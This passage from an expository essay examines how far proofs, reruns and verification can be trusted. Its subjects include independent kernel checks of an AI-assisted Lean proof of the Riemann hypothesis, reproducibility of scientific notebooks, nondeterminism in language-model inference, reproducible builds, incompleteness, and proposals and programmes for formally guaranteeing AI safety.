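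Some of the blueprint method could still be useful in science. Pechersky (2022), in *lean blueprint dependency graph*, asked how to use the blueprint software for a scientific project that didn't involve Lean, and Massot replied that removing the Lean parts would be easy in principle. If a dataset turned out to be faulty, a dependency graph would help researchers find the conclusions that depend on it. But they would have to decide when a claim was well enough supported, and the graph would show only the connections that somebody had noticed.

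## Can anyone repeat the check and get the same answer?

Replay means running a recorded proof through a checker again. The proof is a fixed file, and the checker applies exact rules to it without using random numbers or measuring anything. If two correct checkers both finish, they should give the same result, wherever and whenever they run.

People compare hashes to confirm that they have the same file. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one letter of the file almost certainly gives a completely different string, so two people can check whether their 60-gigabyte files match by comparing 64 characters.

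Two runs can still differ. A checker may run out of memory or time and give no verdict. A newer version of the software may be unable to read an older file. Most people also download a compiled copy of mathlib instead of compiling it themselves, so they trust whoever prepared that copy. A tampered copy could make Lean accept a false proof, which is worse than the delay a missing verdict causes for a correct one.

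### Proofs that stop compiling

The software version matters most for source code, the text the author wrote, because much of it consists of instructions to tactics. If a new release of Lean or mathlib renames a lemma or changes how a tactic works, the old instructions may fail even though the theorem is still true. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) calls such changes "exceedingly common".

*FormalRx* (2026) gives the example of a statement, from a collection of formal problems, that exactly 11 complex numbers at distance 1 from zero solve a certain equation. The statement uses `Complex.abs z` for the distance, but Mathlib has since retired that name, so the statement no longer compiles. Replacing `Complex.abs z` with `‖z‖` fixes it without changing the meaning.

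Some upgrades break many more projects than others. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive of formal projects that AI agents keep up to date. One upgrade in the 4.33 series broke 100 of 143 projects, and a later one broke 3 of 148. The move to version 4.34.0 then broke 97 of 191, which the agents had to repair.

An upgrade can also change what Lean reports about a proof that still compiles. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files on a website written by AI agents. Under Lean 4.36.0, two files no longer compiled, and Lean listed an extra axiom for eight theorems in the others, although nobody had edited them. Lean looks up some supporting facts automatically, and the new version had found a different proof of one of them that used the extra axiom. The theorems still meant the same thing, but the website's claims about their axioms were now wrong.

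Authors can avoid these surprises by pinning a project, which means specifying the exact versions of Lean and mathlib that it needs. Only one of the website's 25 sets of instructions did this. However, *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that if a later version of the library corrects a wrong definition, a pinned project doesn't get the correction.

People can also export the proof object to a file. The file contains no tactics and includes the parts of mathlib the proof uses, so an independent checker can read it without Lean or a downloaded library. People checked the largest proof of 2026 this way.

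### The Riemann hypothesis archive

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

Alpöge published a four-page note and 175,187 machine-written Lean files totaling about 17.4 million lines. The theorem takes one line, `theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := rhOfAll`. The word after the colon refers to mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which experts had written and reviewed long before. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered the argument, so nobody could ask him to explain it step by step.

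Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, reports an independent build. Schiller downloaded the archive, recorded its hash, and compiled it with the pinned version of Lean and a downloaded copy of mathlib. The build finished without errors in 52 hours and 12 minutes on a virtual machine with 20 processor cores, not counting a short stop to double the memory to 62 gigabytes. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Schiller also searched the source for commands that can bypass the kernel, read every matching line, and found none that did.

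Others had larger machines, and Andrew Sutherland of MIT finished compiling the archive on the day of its release. He exported the proof to a 61.6-gigabyte file. Some checkers read this export and others read the compiled files. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists the results as of that evening.

| Checker | Result | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | accepted | all 175,187 files |
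| nanoda | accepted | 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
| con-leche, latest version | accepted | just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | accepted | five files exceeded the normal step limit and passed with a higher one |
| con-leche and con-ron, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | declined | these older versions didn't support one definition in the proof |
| lean4lean, as supplied with Lean 4.36.0 | could not run | it couldn't read the core library of Lean 4.33 |

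No program rejected the proof. When a program gave no verdict, Sutherland could trace the reason to the program's version or settings. The official kernel was still checking the export that evening. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that the kernel had accepted the export too by the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the archive and produced the same export file. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted everything in a separate build.

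These replays partly address Benjamin Friedman's complaint in Proofs and Prompts that believing a Lean certificate is basically an appeal to authority. Sutherland published the export and the commands for checking it, so anyone with a computer that has about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the check. Most people don't own such a computer and have to rely on reports, but they can choose among reports from people who worked independently.

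People also have to decide which files are worth checking. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) is an essay by a psychiatrist whose own attempted proof about magic squares had stopped in Lean at a step the manuscript never proved. A kernel applies the same rules to every author's proof, but the essay leaves open whether dozens of people would have lent their computers overnight to an unknown author.

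### A condition that is always true

J. L. Nielsen's critique of the proof is dated the day the proof was released. Nielsen read the source code from the final theorem downwards and found a condition called `anyGeometry`. The archive defines it as `True`, so everything satisfies it, although its name suggests a requirement about geometry. Nielsen concluded that the files prove only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

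Schiller confirmed the observation. The theorem depends, directly or indirectly, on 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items, including `anyGeometry`. The source also contains a stricter condition, `geoOf`, but the theorem doesn't depend on it.

But Nielsen's conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose an author calls a number "nice" if it equals itself, then proves that every number is nice and that the square of any nice number is at least 0. It follows that the square of every number is at least 0. The word "nice" contributed nothing, but the conclusion is still correct and worth stating. Because the condition is empty, the author must have proved the part about squares without using it.

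Alpöge's theorem is closed, meaning that it has no premises left. An impossible premise would make it worthless, since "if 0 = 1, then the Riemann hypothesis is true" is easy to prove. An empty definition in the final statement would also make it worthless, just as a proof that every number is "nice" is uninformative if "nice" has no meaning. The theorem's statement uses mathlib's definitions of the Riemann hypothesis and the zeta function. Schiller also wrote the statement out in full, without the name `RiemannHypothesis`, and Lean accepted that version.

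Nielsen had anticipated this reply and argued that a kernel checks only how a proof is put together, not whether its reasoning is right. Schiller answers that these are the same thing in a formal proof, because the rules for assembling it are the rules of deduction. Schiller is right as long as the rules are sound and the checker applies them correctly. To show that the proof fails, a critic has to find a wrong statement, an extra axiom or a bug in the checkers.

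Nielsen also objected that the archive defines some intermediate quantities by formulas chosen to fit. Mathematicians do this routinely. To prove that a is at most b, it is enough to find a number h with a ≤ h and h ≤ b, however h was chosen. The kernel still requires a proof of both inequalities.

The critique does show that the archive's names are misleading. One condition is called geometric but has no geometric content, so a reader can't learn from it why the hypothesis is true.

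### What the audit left open

Schiller followed only one of the three kinds of construction that Nielsen criticized. For `anyGeometry`, Schiller found that the archive builds a proof of the condition and copies it, but never visibly extracts information from it. The search could miss some uses. On a small test file, it found all four uses that Schiller had planted for it to detect, but missed one that passed the proof to another theorem. Schiller also didn't try deleting the condition to see whether the rest would still compile.

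The audit had no second checker, and Schiller didn't confirm that the other groups had checked exactly the same archive. There is indirect evidence that they had. *Pruned or Rewritten?* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026) cites two other counts of the items that the theorems depend on, and all three counts are within 24 of each other.

One disagreement remains unexplained. Nielsen mentioned that a run of comparator under a different Lean version ended in a rejection, which Schiller didn't investigate. A version mismatch may be the reason, since mismatches also stopped some of Sutherland's checks. Schiller didn't claim that the audit alone settles the Riemann hypothesis, but the replays with independent checkers do settle it.

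On November 25, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude released a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels in five hours, and all six accepted it. Takamatsu and colleagues compared a version based on Sernau's longer, more readable edition with a copy of the original proof that volunteers had tidied up. Only 47 of the 26,018 declarations (definitions and theorems) in the Sernau-based version matched one in the tidied copy by name and statement. Checking the new proof therefore did more than recheck the old file, although the new proof follows the same mathematical argument.

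None of these checks explains the argument. Rubinstein's draft guide runs to 265 pages and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove.

### Rerunning scientific code

Scientists often publish the programs they used to analyse their data. According to the essay on refereeing, rerunning such an analysis on open data is the nearest thing to a proof checker in medicine and the social sciences. The program and the data are fixed files, so a rerun should give the same numbers, but often the program doesn't run at all.

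The most common reason is a missing dependency, a library the program needs but the author didn't list. The program may also refer to a folder that exists only on one laptop. If the program uses random numbers, for instance to pick a sample, it calculates them from a starting value called a seed. The same seed normally gives the same numbers, but an author who didn't record the seed can't reproduce the sample.

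Ordinary computer arithmetic can also change the result, because computers usually store decimals in a format called floating point, which keeps only about 16 digits. In these two lines, the order of the operations changes the answer:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

In the top line, 10¹⁶ + 1 needs 17 digits, so the computer rounds it back to 10¹⁶. A program that divides a long sum among several processors may add the numbers in a different order on a different machine and get a different total. The difference is usually tiny, but it can matter if a later step depends on whether the total is above or below a threshold. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it calculates with exact whole numbers.

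Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, measured how often Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine code, explanations and results, can be rerun successfully. They searched a large archive of biomedical papers for links to notebooks, then had a program install the listed libraries, rerun the code and compare the results with the originals.

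| Stage | Notebooks |
|---|---|
| Found, from 3,467 publications | 27,271 |
| Written in the programming language Python | 22,578 |
| Came with a standard list of dependencies | 15,817 |
| All listed dependencies could be installed | 10,388 |
| Ran without an error | 1,203 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 879 |

Even among the notebooks whose listed dependencies could all be installed, only about 8% gave the original results. The other 92% were not necessarily wrong, since nobody tried to repair them and a person might have fixed many in a few minutes. Notebooks also let an author run the pieces of code in any order, so someone who later runs them from top to bottom may get a different result. *Understanding experiments and research practices for reproducibility* cites an earlier study which found that about 24% of notebooks on the code-sharing site GitHub ran and about 4% gave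 the same results.

In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022) tested more than 9,000 files written in R, a language for statistics, that researchers had deposited at the Harvard Dataverse between 2010 and 2020. When run in a clean environment, 74% stopped with an error. Simple automatic repairs, such as removing folder addresses and loading missing libraries, lowered this to 56%, according to *OpenSAFELY*, a paper about a platform for analysing health records.

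Reruns succeed much more often when journals require usable files and people put in the effort to run them. In *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (2024), Brodeur and colleagues reported on 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. More than 85% were fully reproducible from the original data and code. They also found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, not counting small problems such as missing packages. In 5,511 reanalyses using other reasonable methods, about 70% of the results held up.

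Rerunning an analysis can repeat coding errors like these. If a researcher types a minus sign instead of a plus, every rerun will give the same wrong number, whereas a kernel replaying a proof would normally reject a step with that mistake. A successful rerun shows that the published number came from the published code, but somebody still has to check that the code does what the paper says.

### Language models at temperature zero

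A language model calculates a score for each possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, it always takes the token with the highest score, so the same question should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

In September 2025, Horace He of the company Thinking Machines explained in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* why a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so it adds the numbers in a different order and the rounding changes. If two tokens have almost equal scores, this can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers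 may then have little in common.

Horace He's team asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After the team rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42.

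An AI grader on an ordinary server might therefore accept an essay in the morning and reject it in the afternoon because more people were using the server. Companies could fix this, but the grader would run somewhat slower. They would also have to keep old models available so that people could repeat a check years later. Even then, a repeatable grader can be wrong, since one that overrates confident writing will give an essay the same inflated score every time.

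### Rebuilding software and repeating experiments

Software developers have come closer to replay. Most people download programs in compiled form and can't easily tell whether a download came from the published source code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Build tools often insert the date or a folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk lists them, so developers have to remove these differences first. People can then compile the program separately and compare hashes, as they did with the export of Alpöge's proof.

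Matching hashes are good evidence that nobody altered the program between the source and the download, unless everyone used the same corrupted compiler. They don't show that the source is safe. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in xz, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The attacker had hidden it in the project's official source package, so people who rebuilt the tool from that package could have got matching hashes for a program that contained the backdoor.

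Repeating an experiment produces new data, so even well-run trials can give different results. If a drug works and each trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect, two trials will give different results 32% of the time. The difference could be due to chance, different patients, or an error in either trial, and the results alone don't show which trial was wrong. Researchers usually need more data to find out, and by then the conditions may have changed again. If two proof checkers give different results for an ordinary proof, however, at least one of them has a bug, and people can find it by looking at the step where the results differ.

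## What do fixed axioms settle, and what do they leave out?

Two clinical trials may disagree because of something neither team thought of, such as a difference in the patients' diets. A formal proof can't depend on an unnoticed assumption, because the checker rejects any step that needs more than the axioms and the stated premises.

Logicians write Γ ⊢ φ ("gamma proves phi") to mean that the formula φ has a derivation from a list of assumptions Γ. If Γ ⊢ φ, then φ also has a derivation from Γ plus any further assumptions. This property, called monotonicity, holds because the checker only compares each line with the assumptions or with earlier lines, and a longer list of assumptions can't make any of those comparisons fail.

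A derivation remains valid even when a new assumption contradicts its conclusion. The five-line derivation from the first section proves r from the premises p, p → q and q → r. If we add the premise "not r", the same five lines still prove r, and a single line now proves "not r". The four premises can't all be true, but the derivations don't show which one to drop.

### Lean's three standard axioms

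Most proofs in Lean need at most three axioms beyond its basic rules. Lean's *Axioms* gives their formal statements, and Lean's *Axioms and Computation* explains them.

| Name | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal, so either can replace the other anywhere | "n is even" and "n + 1 is odd" |
| `Quot.sound` | If an author groups objects by some relation, related objects count as equal in the new grouping | Grouping numbers by their remainder after division by 7 makes 4 and 11 equal |
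| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, a proof may pick one, even if nobody knows how to find it | Picking a solution of an equation after proving only that a solution exists |

Together the three axioms imply the law of excluded middle, which says that for every statement P, either P or "not P" is true. Mathematicians use this law constantly, for example to prove that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. The number √2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. If √2 to the power √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives √2 squared, which is 2. The claim is true either way, but the proof doesn't establish which case holds.

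Constructive mathematicians object to such proofs because they think a proof of existence should provide a way to find the object. Lean's users can follow either school. The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list is empty for 1 + 1 = 2. If a proof uses the placeholder `sorry` for a missing part, the list includes the axiom `sorryAx`.

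Authors can also add their own axioms, and Lean can't check whether these are consistent. Even a reasonable axiom may cause a contradiction. For instance, many programmers assume that a function that works on lists of any type can't depend on the items' type. Reversing a list fits this assumption, since converting each item before or after the reversal gives the same result.

Lean's manual shows that this principle contradicts the standard axioms. Excluded middle lets an author define a function that returns an empty list if the items are natural numbers and otherwise returns the list unchanged. Suppose a list has one item that isn't a number. Applying the function and then converting the item to 42 gives a list containing 42, but converting the item first gives an empty list. The principle implies that these results are equal, so adding it as an axiom would let users prove `False`.

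### What the axioms can't decide

People have adopted contradictory axioms by accident before. In the late nineteenth century it seemed obvious that for every condition there is a set of all the things that satisfy it. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Hales describes two repairs from the same decade. Ernst Zermelo wrote new axioms that allow fewer sets, and Russell developed type theory, in which the definition of Russell's set is ungrammatical. Lean's logic descends from type theory.

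Nobody has found a contradiction in Lean's standard axioms or in the usual axioms of set theory, but Gödel's second theorem showed that any proof that none exists needs some further assumption. For many theorems, a reader has to assume only that the axioms are consistent to conclude that the theorem is true. Kang and Kim give the argument for Π₁ claims, which say that every object passes some check. Suppose Lean proved Fermat's Last Theorem but the theorem was false. Then some numbers a, b, c and n would be a counterexample, and Lean could confirm this by calculation. Lean would then prove both the theorem and its negation, so it would be inconsistent. Therefore, if Lean proves the theorem and is consistent, the theorem is true.

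Consistent axioms still leave questions open. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, applies to the same consistent systems as Gödel's second. In every such system, some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved. Adding that statement as an axiom settles it, but the theorem also applies to the enlarged system, so another statement remains undecided.

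The best-known open question of this kind in set theory is the continuum hypothesis. Georg Cantor proved that there are more points on a line than whole numbers, though both are infinite. He conjectured that no infinite set has a size between the two. If the usual axioms of set theory are consistent, they can't disprove this conjecture, as Gödel showed in 1938, or prove it, as Paul Cohen showed in 1963.

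To show that axioms can't prove a statement, mathematicians find an example that obeys the axioms but breaks the statement, as the Equational Theories Project did with magmas. Some associative operations are commutative and others aren't, so the associative law alone can't settle whether an operation is commutative. Gödel described a collection of sets that obeys all the usual axioms and also the continuum hypothesis, and Cohen showed how to construct collections that obey the axioms but break the hypothesis, so the axioms don't settle it. Lean's logic doesn't settle it either, because set theorists can build models of that logic in which the hypothesis holds and others in which it fails.

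### Is there mathematical truth beyond proof?

Philosophers disagree about what this means for the continuum hypothesis. Realists, including Gödel, think it is true or false and that mathematicians haven't yet found the axioms to settle it. Formalists think mathematics is about what follows from which axioms, so once people know that neither answer follows, nothing is left to discover. Pluralists such as Joel David Hamkins think there are many equally real universes of sets, with the hypothesis true in some and false in others. Constructivists identify truth with having a proof, so they don't accept that an unsettled statement must already be true or false.

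Realism is most convincing for whole numbers. A program could go through all possible Lean proofs and stop if it finds a proof of `False`. It seems that this program will either stop or run forever, whatever anyone can prove about it. A formalist who trusts Lean presumably expects it to run forever, which looks like believing a truth that Lean's own axioms don't prove.

Realism about infinite sets is harder to defend than realism about whole numbers. Nobody can observe infinite sets, and Cohen's method produces many different universes of sets, with no obvious reason to call one the real one. So a person can consistently be a realist about whole numbers but not about the continuum hypothesis. Constructivists avoid the problem of unknowable truths, but they have to give up some familiar theorems or find new proofs of them.

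People on all four sides can use the same proof checker. They can agree that a theorem follows from Lean's axioms and disagree about whether the axioms describe anything. Scientists can't ignore the second question, because their assumptions are supposed to describe the physical world.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s Uranus was visibly off the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's law of gravity. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier suspected that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and he worked out where that planet should be. In September 1846 Johann Galle, using a telescope in Berlin, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position.

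In 1859 Le Verrier reported a similar problem with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves slowly around the sun, and it was moving slightly too fast. The modern figure for the excess is 43 arcseconds per century, or one degree in more than 8,000 years. Le Verrier again proposed unseen matter, either a planet or a group of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon claimed to have seen the planet, which was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, especially during eclipses, but it doesn't exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for the 43 arcseconds without any extra matter.

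A proof checker could have verified the reasoning in both cases. Three premises together implied an orbit that the planet didn't follow, so at least one premise was false.

| Premise | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law of gravity is accurate enough | True | False |
| Astronomers know of every body that matters | False, because Neptune was missing | True |
| The observations are accurate enough | True | True |

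Le Verrier couldn't work out from logic alone which premise to drop, and neither can someone who adds "not r" to the premises of the five-line derivation. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can only test a physical hypothesis together with others. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the idea to all beliefs, even those of logic and mathematics.

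Astronomers tried several changes to reconcile Newton's theory with Mercury's orbit, and each had other consequences that people could check. In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed changing the exponent in Newton's law from 2 to about 2.00000016, and in 1906 Hugo von Seeliger suggested clouds of dust near the sun. Hall's exponent gave the wrong motion for the moon, and the unseen planet that others proposed should have shown up during an eclipse. Einstein's theory explained the orbit without any number adjusted to fit it, and also predicted how much the sun bends starlight, which astronomers measured in 1919. Scientists can therefore usually find out which premise is at fault, but it may take them decades, and no fixed procedure guarantees success.

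A successful prediction doesn't prove its premises. In 1846, Le Verrier predicted Neptune's direction in the sky nearly correctly, even though the orbit he had calculated was about a fifth too large.

Vulcan, a planet proposed in 1859 to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, was a sensible guess because an unseen planet had explained similar irregularities in Uranus's orbit thirteen years earlier. It became a bad guess only as searches failed to find it. Later discoveries can't undermine a formal proof in this way, because adding axioms never invalidates a proof (a property called monotonicity).

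### Proving that an AI system is safe

Some AI researchers want to prove that AI systems will behave safely in the physical world. The best-known proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), combines three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that, if the world model is right, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a probability, such as a chance of harm below one in a million.

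Suppose an AI system controls the water in a tank 100 centimetres deep. According to the world model, opening the valve for a minute raises the water by at most 2 centimetres, and nothing else raises it. The specification is that the tank never overflows. The system checks the level every minute and opens the valve only if the water is at 97 centimetres or below. If the water starts at 99 centimetres or below, it can never rise above 99, so the system meets the specification. But if the valve sticks open or rain gets in, the tank can overflow even though the proof is correct.

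Kang and Kim list four conditions any such proof depends on. The verifier must be sound, the axioms must be consistent, the definition of safety must capture what people mean by it, and the model must match the system people use. The first three also apply to theorems in pure mathematics, but the fourth applies only to claims about the world, and an attacker can look for places where it fails.

The most detailed criticism, Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is mainly about this fourth condition. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain bugs in the landing software, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed. One analysis attributes only around 20% of the risk to software, so even perfect software would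 leave the other 80%.

Dickson thinks the most serious threats from AI are much harder to model than a landing. He thinks proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed measurements to start from. Google's researchers spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, and the map took 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly says that such proposals would require "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

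Even a perfect proof might not match the actual machine. A buyer can check the proof that comes with a DNA synthesizer, but can't easily check that the wires and chips inside match the ones in the proof. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect the hardware.

One commenter on the post replied that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one its supporters made. Nobody needs to simulate a human body to prove that a synthesizer can't make any of the pathogens on a list. This is a good answer for known pathogens, but it doesn't cover a new virus.

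Steve Omohundro, who had co-written another of the papers that Dickson criticized, responded in the discussion on LessWrong. He agreed with most of the specific points but argued that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. He also argued that physicists already have complete laws for everything in ordinary life. Another commenter answered that nobody can predict how water freezes from those laws without also using experiments. In practice, engineers use different approximations for different jobs, and the errors in each would carry over into a proof.

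Another objection applies even to purely software systems. A programmer can prove that a program never overruns its own memory, but proving that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database is much harder, because the proof would need a description of that database and of every other system the program might reach. Omohundro replied that he aimed to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI.

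Part of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Suppose a proof puts the risk of a disaster below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the world model leaves out something important. We can then conclude only that the risk is at most about 1%. Lowering this figure requires a better model rather than a better proof. Dickson accepts that formal models can provide useful estimates but objects to calling them guarantees.

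Dickson also predicted that AI would help with writing proofs but not much with building models, at least until it was far more capable than human experts. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and AI has since reached that level. The verifier's part of the plan is now far more practical than it looked in 2024, but this progress doesn't show that anyone can write an accurate world model for a virus or a society.

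### What happened to ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. The programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in areas such as energy grids with mathematical guarantees of safety. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check the AI's actions before they take effect.

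In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary commercial models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The £18 million for this work went to software tools for writing and checking formal models. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main focus to cybersecurity. Eight projects now share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure.

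Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. She writes in the programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that an international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The plan also treats some of Dickson's objections as open problems. For example, someone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in front of them. The plan proposes monitors that compare a running system with its world model. In the water tank, such a monitor would detect the level rising while the valve was supposed to be closed, and a backup controller could then open a drain. This would protect against some errors in the model if the monitor detected the rise in time and the drain worked.

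The programme has moved its main effort to an area where Dickson's objections are weakest, but this doesn't prove him right. ARIA says it changed direction because AI is progressing quickly and cyberattacks are an urgent problem, and its first projects on physical systems are continuing. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used what it learned to build mathematical models of those supply chains.

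ARIA argues that purely digital attacks are limited because the attacker can only send bits through wires. A defender may therefore be able to describe every possible input to a program, whereas nobody can list everything that might affect a virus in a human body. Somebody still has to specify what the program should do with those inputs, and Ammann writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

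## How much carries over to software?

Software is the field closest to formal mathematics, because the rules of a programming language determine what a program does with any input. The claim that a program sorts every list correctly is therefore a mathematical statement, and a proof assistant can check a proof of it. The program can still fail when a physical computer runs it, for example because of a faulty chip or a lack of memory.

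### What should a sorting program do?

Somebody first has to write a specification, which is easy to get wrong even for a simple task. Suppose a programmer wants to sort lists of numbers and requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order.

The programmer could add that the output must have the same length as the input and contain the same numbers. A faulty program that turns 2, 1, 1 into 1, 2, 2 would still meet this specification. The usual specification is that the output must be in order and be a rearrangement of the input, so that each number appears equally often in both. For any list of numbers, only one output satisfies this.

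The specification still sets no limit on running time. A program could satisfy it by trying every rearrangement until it finds one in order, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. But a slow program like this can be useful as a specification. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leo de Moura suggests that a person and an AI system write a simple program that is obviously correct. The AI system would then write a fast program and prove that the two always give the same output.

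Tests can't show that a program sorts every list, because this is a Π₁ claim and a test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Programmers have found three ways to use proofs instead.

### Proving a program correct once

The most direct way to apply formal proof to software is to prove that a program meets its specification for every input. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the central part of an operating system and controls what other programs can do. (It is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant.) seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and about 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The original proof took about 20 person-years.

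The proof connects several descriptions of the microkernel. The most abstract one specifies what each operation must achieve, a more detailed one specifies how, and the last is the C code. The proof shows that each more detailed version does only what the one before it allows.

CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, is a compiler that translates C programs into instructions for a processor. Leroy's team proved in Rocq that the translated program does only what the original allows. This one proof covers every program that CompCert compiles.

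### Checking each answer

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with each answer, so users can check the answer without trusting the program. Suppose a program reports that 18 is the largest number that divides both 252 and 198. Anyone can check that 18 divides both, but a larger number might too. The program therefore also returns 4 and −5, which satisfy 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide the left side, so it divides 18 and can't be larger than 18.

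SAT solvers use certificates on a much larger scale. These programs look for a way to make a logical formula true, and engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can check it by substituting it into the formula. If it reports that there is no solution, it has to supply a proof. For example, nothing can satisfy all four of the conditions "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q" and "not p or not q", because the first two imply p and the last two imply "not p". A solver can record millions of such steps, and a much simpler program can check them.

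In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used this method on a question about Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². They asked whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825. There are about 3.6 × 10²³⁵⁵ ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so the solver had to rule out huge groups of them at once. Its proof took up 200 terabytes, and a program checked all of it.

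The check showed that a formula has no solution. A person still has to confirm that the formula describes the colouring problem. That is easy here because the formula has only two conditions for each triple, that at least one number is red and at least one is blue.

When the translation is more complicated, people may want a proof that it is correct too. The company StarkWare produces certificates that a program ran to completion. Each certificate is quick to check, but it directly shows only that certain equations have a solution. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) proved in Lean that if the equations have a solution, the program has a complete run. They left out some of the code that combines the equations, so users still have to trust that code. Checking a certificate also relies on a random choice, like the one in the PCP theorem, and has a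 negligible chance of accepting a false claim. Even a correct certificate shows only that the program ran as written, which may not be what its author intended.

The developers of seL4 check their compiler's output in a similar way. They use an automatic tool to prove that the compiled microkernel matches the C code, rather than using a verified compiler like CompCert. Unlike a reproducible build, this also catches bugs introduced by the compiler.

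### Sending the proof with the program

George Necula and Peter Lee proposed proof-carrying code in 1996 as a way to run programs from strangers safely. A computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that a program may use only its own part of the memory. The program's author sends the code with a proof that it follows the policy, and the owner's computer checks the proof before running the code. If someone alters the code on the way, the computer rejects it unless the proof is still valid for the altered code, in which case that code also follows the policy.

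Appel and colleagues built their 2,700-line checker for this purpose. The policy is usually much simpler than a full specification, so a program can follow it and still give wrong answers.

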